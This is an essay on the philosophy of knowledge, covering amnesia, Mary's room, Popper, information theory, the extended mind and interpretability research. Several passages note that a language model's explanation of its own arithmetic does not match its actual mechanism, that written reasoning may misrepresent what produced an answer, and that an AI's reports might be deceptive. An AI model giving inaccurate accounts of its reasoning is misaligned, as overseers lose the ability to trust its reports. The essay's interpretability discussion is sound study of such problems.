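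In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported similar results in other people with amnesia, who learned to read words in mirror writing. Over three successive days of practice, they improved as quickly as people with normal memories, and they still had the skill about three months later. In 1984 Maryann Martone and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people with Huntington's disease, which damages a different part of the brain. These patients learned mirror reading slowly but could recognise the words they had read.

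Brain damage can impair either kind of learning and spare the other, so the brain probably has at least two memory systems. Psychologists call the one for facts and events that people can report declarative memory, and the one for skills procedural memory. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) draws on an older theory that practice gradually turns explicit instructions into automatic routines. H.M. retained his routines from one day to the next but forgot the instructions.

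Many philosophers and psychologists have used the case of H.M. to argue against intellectualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that the procedural and declarative systems are distinct, and that the procedural system holds all of a person's knowledge of how to move while the declarative system holds all their knowledge of truths. They conclude that some know-how involves no knowledge of truths.

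H.M. supports the first premise, but the other two need more support. Pavese, as well as Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, point out that H.M. could not start the task until someone told him what it was. His skill therefore depended partly on declarative knowledge, which the instructions supplied each time. This is true, but it does not explain his progress. He received much the same instructions on the third day as on the first, so whatever reduced his errors must have been in the other memory system.

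A better reply for intellectualists is to question the third premise. If a truth can be grasped practically, people might store it in the procedural system, and H.M. could have learned that a certain way of moving was a way to trace the star without being able to say so. Milner's results don't rule this out. The drawback is that knowledge stored there would lack much of what makes ordinary knowledge of truths useful. The postman can use the station's location to give directions, settle an argument or guess the price of a house, but H.M. could use what he had learned for little except tracing in mirrors.

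### Knowing that as a kind of knowing how

Intellectualists try to explain skill through knowledge of truths. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington instead explain knowledge of truths through know-how. On their account, to know that the station is north of the river is to know how to represent that fact, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action and store traces of it. The postman exercises this know-how when he gives directions or turns left at the bridge.

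Piccinini and Hetherington's account depends on inner representations, a notion Ryle distrusted. They hold that the brain builds models of the body and its surroundings and uses them to guide action. For instance, each eye has a small patch at the back with no receptors, and the visual system fills the gap by extrapolating from the surrounding area. An animal whose models are grounded in the facts already has implicit knowledge. Language adds explicit knowledge, which a person can put into words with little further computation.

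In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, Pezzulo suggests how one mechanism might supply both kinds of knowledge. Someone who reaches for a cup of wine predicts, without thinking about it, how heavy it will feel, and adjusts their grip. If they run the same prediction without moving, they can estimate the cup's weight and use that for other purposes, such as deciding whether the cup would hold down some papers.

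"Knowing how" may be too strong a term for what a visual system does. Ryle himself remarked that a well-regulated clock keeps good time, but nobody calls it intelligent. The brain reliably fills in the blind spot, yet it is not obvious that anyone knows how to do it. If "knows how to represent" means only "is able to represent", the proposal makes the more modest claim that knowing a fact is an ability. That is plausible, especially for a postman who still knows where the station is while he is asleep. But it leaves open the format of his knowledge, because the ability to represent the station's location could rest on a sentence, a map or a set of connection strengths.

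### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model can perform a task and also describe how it does so, and researchers can compare that description with what happens inside the model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for addition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced how it reached 95. They built a simplified substitute for the network, with parts that are easier to interpret, then checked their findings by changing activations in the real model.

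The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One dealt only with the last digits, and went straight from a 6 and a 9 to an answer ending in 5, as if from a memorised table. The other estimated the size of the sum from something near 36 and something near 60. If this estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, combining the two paths gives 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model never has to carry a 1, because the estimate already allows for it.

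When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. This method is correct, but the model had used a different one. It probably learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but developed its own method because that method helped it predict the right answers.

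H.M. had lost most of one memory system. The model is undamaged and stores both its skill at addition and its description of that skill in a single set of weights, yet the description doesn't match the skill. Like the ball players who misdescribe their own eye movements, the model gives an explanation that is poor evidence of how it adds. Its correct answers are also no evidence that it carries digits. The method it describes can still be useful. If the model writes out its working, the carried digit becomes part of the text it reads next and can affect the rest of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied only sums that the model answered immediately.

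Both sides of the argument about skill could claim this result. The model's skill does not consist in consulting the rule that it states, as Ryle would expect. But an intellectualist could describe an entry in the table of last digits as a small truth, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The same entry also became active outside plain sums, for example when the model had to predict a year in a journal citation, so it is more than a reflex to a plus sign. It has its effect whenever the right digits appear, without the model having to select it, and this is the kind of automatic mechanism that Stanley needs to stop the regress. Even with this much detail about the mechanism, it is still a matter of choice whether to call the entry a known truth or part of an ability. (Training can change the mechanism as well, since some small networks pass from memorising sums to using a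 general rule.)

### Seeing as a way of knowing

A cognitive map might hold the layout of the postman's main square but would not hold the exact look of the stone. In *Knowledge of things*, Duncan (2018) defends a broader version of Russell's notion of acquaintance that covers tables and people as well as immediate appearances.

Duncan gives the example of walking into a restaurant to meet a friend. He sees eight tables and a shirt in a very particular shade of green. He has not counted the tables, so he does not believe that there are eight, but he is aware of all of them. He considers this awareness knowledge, even though it consists in being conscious of objects and their properties rather than believing anything about them. A table cannot be true or false, so neither can the awareness of it. The awareness can still be accurate or inaccurate, and someone who hallucinates a table has no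 such knowledge of it.

Most philosophers would say that seeing the tables only gives him evidence, and that knowledge begins when he forms a belief. Even those, like Chalmers, who accept that people are directly acquainted with their own experiences usually add that knowing anything about those experiences requires a belief.

Duncan (2022) argues against this in *Reasoning with knowledge of things*. Nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from what they do not know, but people gain knowledge by reasoning from how things look and sound. For example, a customer hears a cashier's tone, associates it with sarcasm and works out that the cashier is annoyed. The customer probably has no beliefs about exactly which tones are sarcastic, or about how this varies between settings. He reasons from the tone itself, so his awareness of the tone must be knowledge.

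Some philosophers reject the principle about reasoning. Someone who counts 53 marbles when there are 52 can infer that there are approximately 53, and he seems to know this even though he started from a falsehood. Duncan replies that such people are relying on other things they know. A more serious problem is that the principle was meant for beliefs, whose faults can carry over to whatever someone infers from them. Extending it to awareness assumes that hearing a tone clearly must be knowledge to be a good starting point for reasoning, but it might not need to be.

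The customer may also believe that the cashier is speaking "like that", where "like that" refers to the tone he hears. But the detail in this belief still has to come from his hearing. Duncan is right that people reason with more detail than their beliefs contain, whether or not awareness counts as knowledge.

### What Mary gains

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that if she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns must be a non-physical fact.

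If Mary gains a fact, her brain should acquire something that can combine with her other thoughts. She can now think that this is what her colleagues see when they look at tomatoes, or that blood probably looks the same. An activity pattern in her visual system might serve as a new symbol in these thoughts, linked to her older concept of red. This would fit the view of philosophers who say she learns an old fact in a new way, like the man who realises that the burning trousers are his own. Jackson, who later abandoned the argument, originally held that the non-physical qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. That view fits less well, because the redness could not then have caused the change in her brain that stores her new belief.

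David Lewis, developing an idea of Laurence Nemirow's, answered that Mary gains the abilities to recognise red, imagine it and remember seeing it, but no new fact. On this view, her brain need not store a new proposition. The change would be in the connections that let her sort tomatoes by ripeness or picture a red door, and researchers would find it by testing what she can do.

Lewis's answer depends on a difference between knowing how and knowing a truth. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Mary's new abilities might amount to factual knowledge. Cath (2008) examined this conflict, and later argued that some intellectualists can give much the same answer to Jackson. Earl Conee raised a different problem. If Mary had no visual imagination, she could not picture the tomato once she looked away, but she would surely know what red looks like while she was looking at it.

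Conee answers that Mary becomes acquainted with red. She already knew a great deal about the colour, as someone can read everything about a city without having been there, and now she is aware of the colour itself. This is knowledge of a thing in Duncan's sense, and it could consist entirely in the activity of her visual system while she looks, with nothing stored. But then it should end when she closes her eyes, and most people would say that she still knows what red is like. Conee's answer therefore needs an account of memory, and Duncan treats memory as a less clear case than seeing.

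In a real brain, a single look at a tomato would probably produce a new pattern of activity, alter some connections and give Mary something new to think with, so finding one of these changes would not rule out the others. But if Mary had H.M.'s amnesia, one change could last without another. The morning after seeing the tomato, back in her room, she would deny ever having seen a colour. If she were then quicker than before at picking out red things, she would have kept part of the ability that Lewis describes without remembering the experience that gave it to her.

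## Whether objects contain knowledge

Mary learned about colour from books in her black-and-white room, and the books stay there when she leaves. Most people would say the books contain a great deal of knowledge. If that is literally true, knowledge can exist in a room with nobody in it. But it may be only a figure of speech, in which case the books contain ink and there is knowledge only when someone has read them.

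### A library without readers

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that objects literally contain knowledge. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) distinguishes physical objects, mental states, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. He calls these contents objective knowledge and holds that they exist whether or not anyone knows or believes them.

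Popper asks the reader to imagine two disasters. In both, people lose all their machines and tools, along with everything they have learned about making and using them. In the first, the libraries survive, and so does people's capacity to learn from books. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too. Popper thinks civilisation would recover from the first disaster after much suffering, but would take many thousands of years to recover from the second. The survivors are equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference must come from the books.

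Popper's thought experiment is a good argument that books store something important outside people's heads. It is a weaker argument that knowledge needs no knower, because Popper assumes the survivors can still learn from books. If the libraries survived but nobody could ever learn to read again, recovery would be as slow as if the books had burned.

Popper would answer that a book needs only a possible reader to contain knowledge. If a computer printed tables of logarithms to fifty decimal places and nobody ever looked at most of the figures, each figure would still be a piece of mathematical knowledge. If humanity died out, visitors from space might decipher the tables. He compares a book to a nesting box in his garden. For some years the birds seemed not to notice it, and then some blue tits began to build in it but soon gave up. Whether the box was suitable for birds did not depend on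 whether any had used it.

Popper counts false theories and unsolved problems as objective knowledge, so he does not use "knowledge" to mean something that has to be true. His disagreement with other philosophers is therefore partly about the word. But he also claims that contents have properties nobody gave them, and this claim does not depend on how "knowledge" is defined. He says people invented the counting numbers but had to discover which ones are prime. Similarly, two books in a library may contradict each other even if nobody has read both.

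Popper later argued that theories are real because they have effects. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) points out that people have changed the physical world far more by using scientific theories than by using scissors or screwdrivers. A materialist would reply that only the copies of a theory exist, on paper and in brains, and that these copies cause all the effects. This reply seems sufficient to explain the effects, at least. Newton's theory has affected how bridges are built only through engineers who had learned it or machines that someone had programmed with it. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role of critical people in producing it.

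### A motor that works

Baird (2002), in *Thing Knowledge*, argues that Thomas Davenport's electric motor itself bears knowledge of electromagnetism, which Davenport could not have expressed in words or equations. Davenport was a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling and no training in electromagnetism. He built the motor after seeing a demonstration of Joseph Henry's electromagnet, and patented it in 1837. It could drive a printing press.

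A motor is not a belief and is neither true nor false, so Baird drops belief from his account of knowledge and replaces truth with function. On this account, a device bears knowledge if it reliably does what its maker wants. He notes that people already call a wheel "true" when it spins without wobbling. A working device also has some of the advantages of a true statement. Anyone can look up the atomic number of plutonium without learning how chemists discovered the element, and an engineer can build a light-detecting tube into a new instrument without learning how its inventors developed it. Wanting to get online does not fix a broken network card, because whether a device works, like whether a statement is true, does not depend on what anyone wishes.

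Baird's own examples show the difficulty. The designers of an instrument for analysing metals found that the readings from their light-detecting tubes depended on exactly where the light landed. They did not know why, but a quartz plate that spread the light solved the problem, and the finished instrument worked reliably. If working reliably is enough for a thing to bear knowledge, a spider's web might bear knowledge of catching insects, and the solar system might bear knowledge of gravity. Baird would rather accept this than have to settle what every designer intended. He eventually suggests that a thing must be made by a person to bear knowledge, though he is not entirely satisfied with that requirement.

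That requirement seems arbitrary, since a spider's web does its job as well as a fishing net. But a more modest claim about Davenport's motor is that it is excellent evidence of what he knew, and that another mechanic could learn from it as he had learned from Henry's magnet. This can be true even if all the knowledge is in the mechanics' minds.

### Marks and conventions

Popper's opponents say that a book without a reader is only paper with black spots on it. Their best evidence is that the spots could have meant something else. A box labeled "Gift" holds a present if the label is in English and poison if it is in German, and examining the ink won't show which. John Searle called this kind of meaning "derived" because written words get it from people who already have thoughts.

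Suppose a clerk records which side of a river a station is on by enciphering one word. The clerk moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the number of places given by the matching letter of a secret key (A for none, B for one, and so on), and writes down XQJVN. Someone who deciphers this with the key KCSCG will get NORTH, and someone who uses FCPCG will get SOUTH. Other keys give every other five-letter word. So the five letters on the paper cannot, by themselves, contain the information that the station is north of the river.

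Marks can have meaning even when nobody can read them. Scribes in Bronze Age Greece kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now known as Linear B. Nobody could read it for about three thousand years, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 and the tablets turned out to include records of sheep and wool. They already had that meaning before 1952 because of the scribes who wrote them, just as a coded message has one correct reading if its writer used one particular key. If meaning depends on readers, it is therefore more sensible to require only some connection to readers, who may be long dead or not yet born.

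### Flint's sealed container

Flint looked for a definition of knowledge that didn't mention readers. He imagined a sealed shipping container in which animals, plants and computers were moving about, and someone pointing to one region and claiming that knowledge was accumulating there. He wanted to know what this claim would mean physically, without assuming which parts of the container were agents or computers. His motive was practical. If a robot vacuum cleaner were learning a lot about the psychology of the people in the house, he would want to find out by looking inside it, since its own reports might be deceptive.

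He first considered whether knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does while someone draws a map on it. But a computer can store the same map in its memory as a pattern of charges that looks nothing like a coastline.

Mutual information does not depend on looks. For two things X and Y, it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X) and H(Y) are the uncertainty about each, in bits, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. This is the quantity that probes estimate in a neural network, written in another way.

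Suppose someone hides a ball in one of eight boxes, all equally likely, and a computer with a camera finds it and stores the number of the box. Identifying one box out of eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so the entropy of the ball's location, H(X), is 3 bits, and so is the entropy of the stored number, H(Y). The box and the stored number always match, so only eight combinations are possible and H(X,Y) is also 3 bits. The mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. If the computer had instead stored a random number from 1 to 8, there would be 64 equally likely combinations, H(X,Y) would be 6 bits, and the mutual information would be zero.

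| What the computer stores | H(X) | H(Y) | H(X,Y) | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The number of the box | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The number in a fixed secret code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only whether the number is above 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A random number | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The formula has no term for whether anyone can read the record. If everyone who knew the secret code died and the computer was lost, its record would still contain three bits of information about where the ball had been.

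Mutual information is far too common to be what Flint needed. Light from the ball strikes the computer's case as well as the camera, and it knocks electrons about and breaks chemical bonds in the case. Those tiny changes depend on where the ball is, so the case could carry as much information about the ball as the memory does. In practice it might carry less, because light from everything else in the container disturbs it too, but it would carry some. So would a rock orbiting the Earth, which absorbs light from what everyone below is doing. Mutual information also fails to capture self-knowledge, because a rock always has complete information about its own state, while a computer that examines its own circuits and draws a diagram of them does not increase its mutual information with itself.

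Flint next tried counting as knowledge only the information in what he calls a digital abstraction layer. A memory cell in a computer can hold its electrons in a vast number of arrangements, but engineers sort these into two groups, 0 and 1. Anyone who knows which group every cell is in can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where any electron is. The four bases of DNA form a similar layer. This proposal excludes the scratches on the computer's case because they are not part of such a layer.

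The counterexample is a video recorder. A machine that merely stores everything its camera receives holds an enormous amount of information. If it replaces an hour of footage of the container with the note "box 5", it has something far more useful, but its mutual information with the container has fallen. No calculation on stored data can raise that mutual information. Yet working out a model from observations is one of the main ways people come to know things, and Flint would be more worried by a vacuum cleaner that had worked out how people think than by one with a disk full of video.

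### Go-karts and a lost ship

The remaining proposal concerns what the information does. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, another post in his series, Flint describes a computer-driven go-kart that uses a camera to plan its way round a right-hand bend. If someone could freeze the world as the kart entered the bend and replace the bend with a left-hand one, the kart would do worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally, because it had already planned for a right-hand one. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do equally well in either case, as would one that does the same while recording everything on a hard drive. Flint suggests measuring knowledge by how much worse a thing does when someone suddenly moves it to different surroundings. By this test, the kart that plans has knowledge of the bend, but the one that only records does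 not.

Suppose a ship's crew makes an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. By this test, there was never any knowledge on board, because nobody's actions depended on the map. Flint finds that hard to accept, because anyone visiting the ship could have watched the map taking shape. He argues that it doesn't help to say the crew might have survived and used the map, because the ship could have been heading for a storm that was certain to destroy it.

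The test may also count too many things as knowledge. A tree that grows up in a steady west wind braces its trunk and roots against it, and would do worse than a native tree if moved to a place where the wind blows from the south. Few people would say the tree knows about the wind.

A commenter on the post points out that Flint treats the sunken map and the recording go-kart differently. Someone could retrieve the hard drive and find accurate readings, just as someone could board the ship and find an accurate map. If unused information counts in one case, it should count in the other. The commenter adds that the cases still differ in degree, because a driver could steer by a map immediately but would need a lot of calculation to work out the shape of the track from the raw readings. That difference is closer to what Flint was looking for than any of his four proposals.

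### Letting the rock know

Some of Flint's readers thought he had given up on mutual information too soon. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, suggested starting with a very thin notion of knowledge, on which any object knows about whatever it shares information with. On this view, even a screw has a kind of know-how, since it fits into threaded holes and goes deeper when someone turns it the right way. Richer notions would come later. For example, information would count as accessible for a goal if having it made the object better at reaching that goal. Flint liked the simplicity of this but replied that one would then have to define a goal.

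Under Flint's opening post, a commenter called duck_master accepted that the rock knows about human affairs. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on that view. The answer was that an object can still lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing connects it to that fact. This is a consistent way to use the word, but it doesn't distinguish a vacuum cleaner with a disk full of video from one with a working model of its owners, which is the difference Flint set out to find.

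### How hard the record is to read

Other commenters wanted to define knowledge relative to someone who might use it. According to one proposal, a map contains knowledge of a coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his steering to the coast by looking only at the map. Ten thousand hours of video from passing ships would contain less of this knowledge, because he would have to watch the video before he could steer by it. The sunken map contains knowledge for him if he could use it once it was on his ship.

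Flint objected that there must be an objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien tablet that teaches physics, designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. The difference is real, but the proposal can allow for it. Solubility is an objective fact about salt, even salt that never gets wet, though it concerns what would happen in water. Likewise, it can be an objective fact about the tablet that a great many kinds of reader could learn from it with little effort. Popper's nesting box was suitable for birds in the same sense.

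The usefulness of a record depends on how many questions it helps answer, as well as how easy it is to read. Flint gives the example of someone who records the moon's path over many nights by cutting marks in wood. The marks are easy to read, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics would be much more useful, even in a format that is harder to decode.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a mathematical version of reader-relative information. They describe an observer by a set V of the methods of prediction available to it. Their measure is

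I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the record and Y is what the observer wants to predict. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any method in V can achieve without the record, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the record. If V contains every possible method, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

In the eight-box example, the computer could mix the box's number with random padding and encipher the result with a strong cipher, so that the same box never gives the same record twice. The record would still carry 3 bits in the ordinary sense, because only one box fits it. But an observer with no key and limited computing power could do no better than assign each box a probability of one in eight. That observer's uncertainty is 3 bits with or without the record, so the usable information is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. For an observer with the key, it is 3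 bits.

Deciphering the record therefore creates usable information, although it can never create mutual information. This resolves the video recorder example, because an observer that can read a stored number but cannot interpret pictures gets no usable information from the footage and three bits from the note "box 5". It also explains why different probes gave different results on the Othello network, since a linear probe is an observer that can only compute a weighted sum. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a network's state can contain a lot of information about something but little that such an observer can use.

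The same approach can handle mistakes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the usable information in a single case can be negative, when the observer would have done better to ignore the record. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 93 per cent to the box named in the record and 1 per cent to each of the other seven. If the record is right, the reader gains log₂(0.93 / 0.125), or about 2.9 bits. If it is wrong, the reader loses about 3.6 bits.

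For a human navigator, then, the sunken map contains plenty of usable information and the orbiting rock contains almost none. The sea keeps people from reaching the map, but the formula concerns only whether they could interpret it. The formula also shows that Popper's requirement that somebody could in principle decipher a book needs a limit on the decipherer's powers, because without one the rock would meet the requirement too.

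### Structure and noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that, unlike usable information, does not depend on choosing something to predict. Every program that could predict a set of data within a given time limit has a total, which is its length plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of the program with the smallest total is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can find in the data. The corrections to that program's predictions are what looks random to the same observer.

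Flint asked in his comments what distinguishes a random string from an account of the laws of physics, if both are hard to compress. One partial answer is that a page of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the digits better than a very short one that gives every digit the same chance.

The measure also explains how something can gain knowledge without gaining new data. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Since a short description of the rules and the training method is enough to produce the trained network, the standard theories imply that it learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues think this is plainly wrong. An observer with unlimited time could work out everything from the rules, but a real player cannot, and so gains a lot from the patterns the network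 has found.

However, epiplexity measures structure, not truth. A detailed atlas of an imaginary continent could have as much structure as an atlas of a real one. A theory of what knowledge objects contain would also have to include some connection to the world, such as the one mutual information measures.

### Information that keeps something going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs in order to go on existing. Unlike Millikan's theory of content, their definition does not depend on how the system evolved, so it applies equally to a cell that someone built yesterday.

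To measure the knowledge in a system, one compares what happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the connections between the system and its surroundings. For example, some birds hide food and remember where. If someone moved each bird to another part of the forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of the birds would die over a year. Swapping rocks between fields would not make the rocks crumble any faster.

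The researcher has to choose a measure of how well a system is surviving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use low entropy, which means roughly that the system stays within a small range of its possible states. They chose it because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium. The value of the information is this measure in the real case minus the same measure in the scrambled one. It can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

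Some of the information may not affect survival. Suppose an animal's food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the animal knows which one. It also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic. To measure the semantic information, the researcher looks for the most thorough scrambling that leaves survival unaffected and counts the bits that remain.

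*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager that finds food with a sensor, and measured survival by the forager's expected lifetime. According to *The Physics of Life* (2025), adding noise to the sensor did not affect survival until the noise reached a certain level, after which survival fell steadily.

Testing whether information helps an object last gives the right answer for the orbiting rock. The rock has a great deal of information about human affairs, but none of it is semantic, because scrambling all of it would not shorten the rock's existence.

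The sunken map is a harder case because the answer depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the map alone, its semantic information is zero, because the paper would rot just as fast with a different coast drawn on it. If the system is the ship with its crew, the answer also depends on which voyages the researcher considers. For this voyage alone, the map has no semantic information, because the ship was heading into a storm that nobody could survive and a scrambled map would have made no difference. But the method compares averages over many cases. Among all the ships whose crews map coasts, some return along the same coast and use their maps to avoid the rocks, so scrambling the maps would sink more ships. The map therefore has semantic information when the researcher treats it as one of many. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their results depend on such choices and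 discuss ways to make the choices more objective.

This would leave out too much as an account of knowledge. An astronomer's knowledge of distant galaxies probably does nothing to keep her alive, so it would count among the 1,000 useless bits. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim to define knowledge, and their method is a good way to find out which information a system depends on.

### Otto's notebook

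Some objects are so closely tied to a person that it is hard to say whether the information belongs to the object or the person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he takes everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street too.

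Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They do not claim this for every book a person owns, but Otto always has his notebook with him, finds things in it easily, trusts what he finds automatically, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

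An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. Clark and Chalmers reply that nobody describes Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory, and that explaining Otto's trip in two steps adds nothing. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the ink marks in the notebook get their meaning from convention, whereas brain states do not. This difference is real, but it matters less here than it did for the book in the empty room, because Clark and Chalmers's system includes a reader. They need to show only that Otto and the notebook together store the belief.

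Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, argues that their reasoning works only if we think of knowledge objectively, roughly as Popper did. A person then has a piece of knowledge by standing in the right relation to it, and need not hold all of it in their head. Even on that view, whether someone knows something depends largely on that relation. If Otto dropped his notebook from a ferry, he would no longer know the museum's address, even though it might stay legible on the seabed for weeks and a diver who found it could learn where the museum is.

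## Why the question about agents is treated as the easier one

It is hard to say what the marks in a notebook on the seabed are about, and whether they count as knowledge while nobody is reading them. Most researchers start instead with people, animals or language models, and treat how an agent represents what it knows as the easier question. They seldom argue for this, and no single author defends the whole case, but what they say and do suggests an argument with four premises.

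1. An agent uses its internal states, and the way it uses a state narrows down what the state is about.
2. Researchers can alter an agent's states and observe the effects.
3. They can ask what a state encodes without first defining knowledge.
4. A capable agent must encode something about its surroundings, so there is something to find.

### Working out what Karl believes

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter getting to know a man called Karl. She starts with every physical fact about him, including the light and sound that reach him, the charge of each particle in his body, his past, and what he would do in other circumstances. She does not know what Karl believes or wants, or what his words mean, and she has to "solve for the rest".

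Lewis thinks the problem has a solution because common sense already contains a theory of how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and action. He sets out this theory as six principles. According to his Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reason to do what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe roughly what the interpreter would have believed on the same evidence, including any mistakes.

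Suppose Karl crosses the bridge to the north bank with a suitcase. He may want to catch a train and believe that the station is north of the river. Or he may want to avoid the station and believe that it is south of the river, which would make the same walk just as reasonable. The principle of charity rules out the second explanation if Karl has lived in the town for years and has often seen the station.

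Most of the other principles concern language. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!", the interpreter can work out that it means a lion is present, because Karl wants to shout it only when there is one and thinks his neighbours want the same. Lewis would identify Karl's beliefs and desires first, then use them to work out his language.

The interpreter therefore considers both what causes a state and what the state leads Karl to do. Chalmers notes that theories of content increasingly combine the two. The information a state carries is a good guide to its content in perception, but a poorer one for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. For abstract ideas, how a thinker uses the state is a better guide, though it often leaves several contents possible.

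What Karl's states mean may depend partly on what such states usually do in other people. Lewis (1983) gives the analogy of a faulty pocket calculator in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. In every other calculator of that model, a certain electrical state stores a particular number in register 17. The faulty one can get into the same state, but the state doesn't have its normal effects there. Lewis thinks we should still say that the number is in register 17, because of what the state does in calculators of that kind.

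Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, and he used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question. He was not proposing a way to find out what anyone believes. His argument supports the first premise as a claim about what gives a state its content, and that claim could be correct even if nobody could ever discover Karl's beliefs.

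### Thought logging

Chalmers thinks AI makes Lewis's imaginary problem more of a real task. He proposes "thought logging", building a system that takes a full description of an AI system, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and lists the AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. His example log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Since a system might have infinitely many beliefs, the log could include only the active ones, the most important ones or those that match a search. More ambitious logs would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

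Lewis's interpreter needs a complete physical description of Karl, but nobody has such a description of a human brain. Researchers have a nearly complete one of an artificial network, and they can also edit the network's states, as they did in the Othello experiments. The second premise is therefore much closer to true for artificial networks than for brains.

Thought logging also relies on the third premise. An entry in the log can be false, so writing one doesn't require solving Gettier's problem. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers would log "generalized" attitudes, such as a system's goals and its model of the world, which even a thermostat can have in a simple form.

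But this shortcut works for objects too. A historian can ask what a map encodes about a coast without deciding whether the map contains knowledge. Flint's question was harder because he wanted to define knowledge itself. The question about the postman becomes just as hard if we ask whether he really knows where the station is, rather than what he has stored about it. So the third premise shows that asking what is stored is easier than asking whether it counts as knowledge, but not that agents are easier to study than objects.

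Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades. No theory yet fully explains how a system's computational states determine its attitudes, and he concludes that each existing method could supply only part of a log. A standard probe detects only what researchers chose to look for. Its training examples are easy to label for Othello boards but much harder to label for ordinary subjects. It is also unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it may omit or misrepresent what led to the answer.

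Another method, the sparse autoencoder, lets researchers look for concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a network that learns to copy another network's activations through a very large middle layer, in which only a few units can be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will then stand for one thing. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time, to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

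Such units could supply a running list of active concepts, but that would provide much less information than a list of thoughts. If the units for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The list also does not show whether the model has adopted the instruction as a goal or is only reading about it. Chalmers wrote this in early 2025, and the later research on individual neurons may have made concepts easier to read, but distinguishing a goal from a belief is a separate problem.

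### Robots without maps and a steam governor

The fourth premise is the most controversial, because some researchers have argued that intelligent behaviour does not need representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued this in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), claiming that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair again, for example, does not need to remember where the chair is. The robots in Brooks's laboratory had no central map. They had layers of control, each of which connected the sensors to the motors fairly directly. One layer kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

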